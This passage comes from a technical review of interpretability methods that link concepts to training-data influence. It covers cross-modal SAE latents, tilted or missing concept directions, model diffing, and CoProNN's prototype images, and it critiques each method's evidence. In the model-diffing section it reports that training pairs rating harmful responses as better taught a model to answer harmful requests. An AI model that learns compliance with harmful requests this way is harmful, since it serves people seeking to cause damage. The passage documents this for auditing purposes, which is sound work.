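In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) go further, using models that take both images and text. They insert a sparse autoencoder into a middle layer and train it so that each latent covers a compact region of the image and matches the phrase that describes it. For each training example, they multiply each latent's activation by how fast the example's estimated influence changes with that activation. The result resembles the table of training images by features, but the entries measure influence instead of shares of the score, and they can trace each entry to a phrase or region.

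To test the latents, Yao and colleagues removed the 256 most influential ones from a model that answers questions about pictures. This changed 38.3% of its answers, compared with 8.3% when they removed the 256 most active latents. The output depends on the latents they found, but the test doesn't show whether the cited training examples mattered, and they have not checked that by retraining.

They also recalculated the influence without the picture. The ranking of latents stayed similar, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.80, while the correlations for training examples ranged from −0.80 to −0.56. They conclude that the picture changes which examples support an answer more than it changes the concepts involved. But a correlation of −0.80 means the order almost reversed, which would be odd if the picture only changed which examples mattered. The latent correlations use absolute values. If the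 example correlations don't, this contrast could appear because all the scores changed sign, even if the same examples remained the most influential.

### A wrong or missing direction

An auditor who chooses a direction knows which shared property a cited example is supposed to illustrate, but only if the direction is named correctly. In the earlier example with three training images, the vectors for shape and tag were (1, 2) for A, (2, 0) for B and (1, 0) for C. With the correct "young wrist" direction, (1, 0), the vector filter scores them 1, 2 and 1. With the direction tilted by tags, (1, 0.5), it scores them 2, 2 and 1. A now ties for first because of its tag, and the auditor would take it as an example of a young wrist.

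A missing direction is also a problem, since she can't ask which images taught the network about tags if she has never thought of tags. Xiao and Aranguri partly solve this by comparing the model's responses before and after the late stage of training. They calculated the activation difference for each prompt, then grouped prompts and training pairs by similarity. One group showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold. Another contained harmful requests that the model now answered, along with training pairs in which the harmful response was marked as better. Nobody had to specify the fault in advance, but a person had to read the groups and recognise it. The method also requires the earlier version of the model and the training data, which few outside auditors have.

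The slower methods also inherit the errors of influence estimates, because *Concept Influence* and Yao and colleagues both approximate H⁻¹. Changing what the formula measures doesn't improve that approximation.

### Example images for each concept

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *CoProNN*, combine examples and concepts in the other way. An expert on insects gave them three concepts, such as "fuzzy orange", that distinguish five species of wild bee. They used an image generator to make pictures of each concept and passed these through the classifier along with random images. To explain a new photograph, they find the ten images from this collection whose activation vectors are closest to the photograph's. If six of them are "fuzzy orange", that concept scores 0.6. The user sees the concepts that score at least 0.4, and each can be shown with a picture.

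The pictures make a term like "fuzzy orange" easier to understand, and the user knows from the label what to look for in them. But the pictures are not training images, so they can't show which images the network learned from. The explanation is also worded as "class A because concept X is present", although the scores measure whether the concept is present in the activations, not whether the prediction depends on it.

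Chiaburu and colleagues judged the explanations by how well they matched the concepts the expert expected for each species. This measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

They also ran a study in which 80 people identified the bees in ten photographs with the classifier's help. They left those who got fewer than four right out of the analysis. Of the remaining 75, 34 saw explanations and 41 saw only the predictions.

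| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average correct out of 10 | 8.05 | 8.24 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 29.3% | 23.5% |

The classifier was right about eight of the ten photographs, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 8. The difference of 0.19 between the groups has a standard error of about 0.34, so it is indistinguishable from chance. A study of this size could reliably detect a difference of about one photograph in ten, but detecting one of 0.19 would take more than 900 people per group. The difference in how often people accepted wrong predictions is no clearer, since one group accepted 24 of 82 and the other 16 of 68.

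Of the 34 people who saw explanations, 21 said the explanations helped them understand causality, which the scores don't measure. This seems to be the only study of people using such a combination. It had no group that saw only examples or only concepts, so even a clear improvement would have shown only that the combination was better than no explanation.
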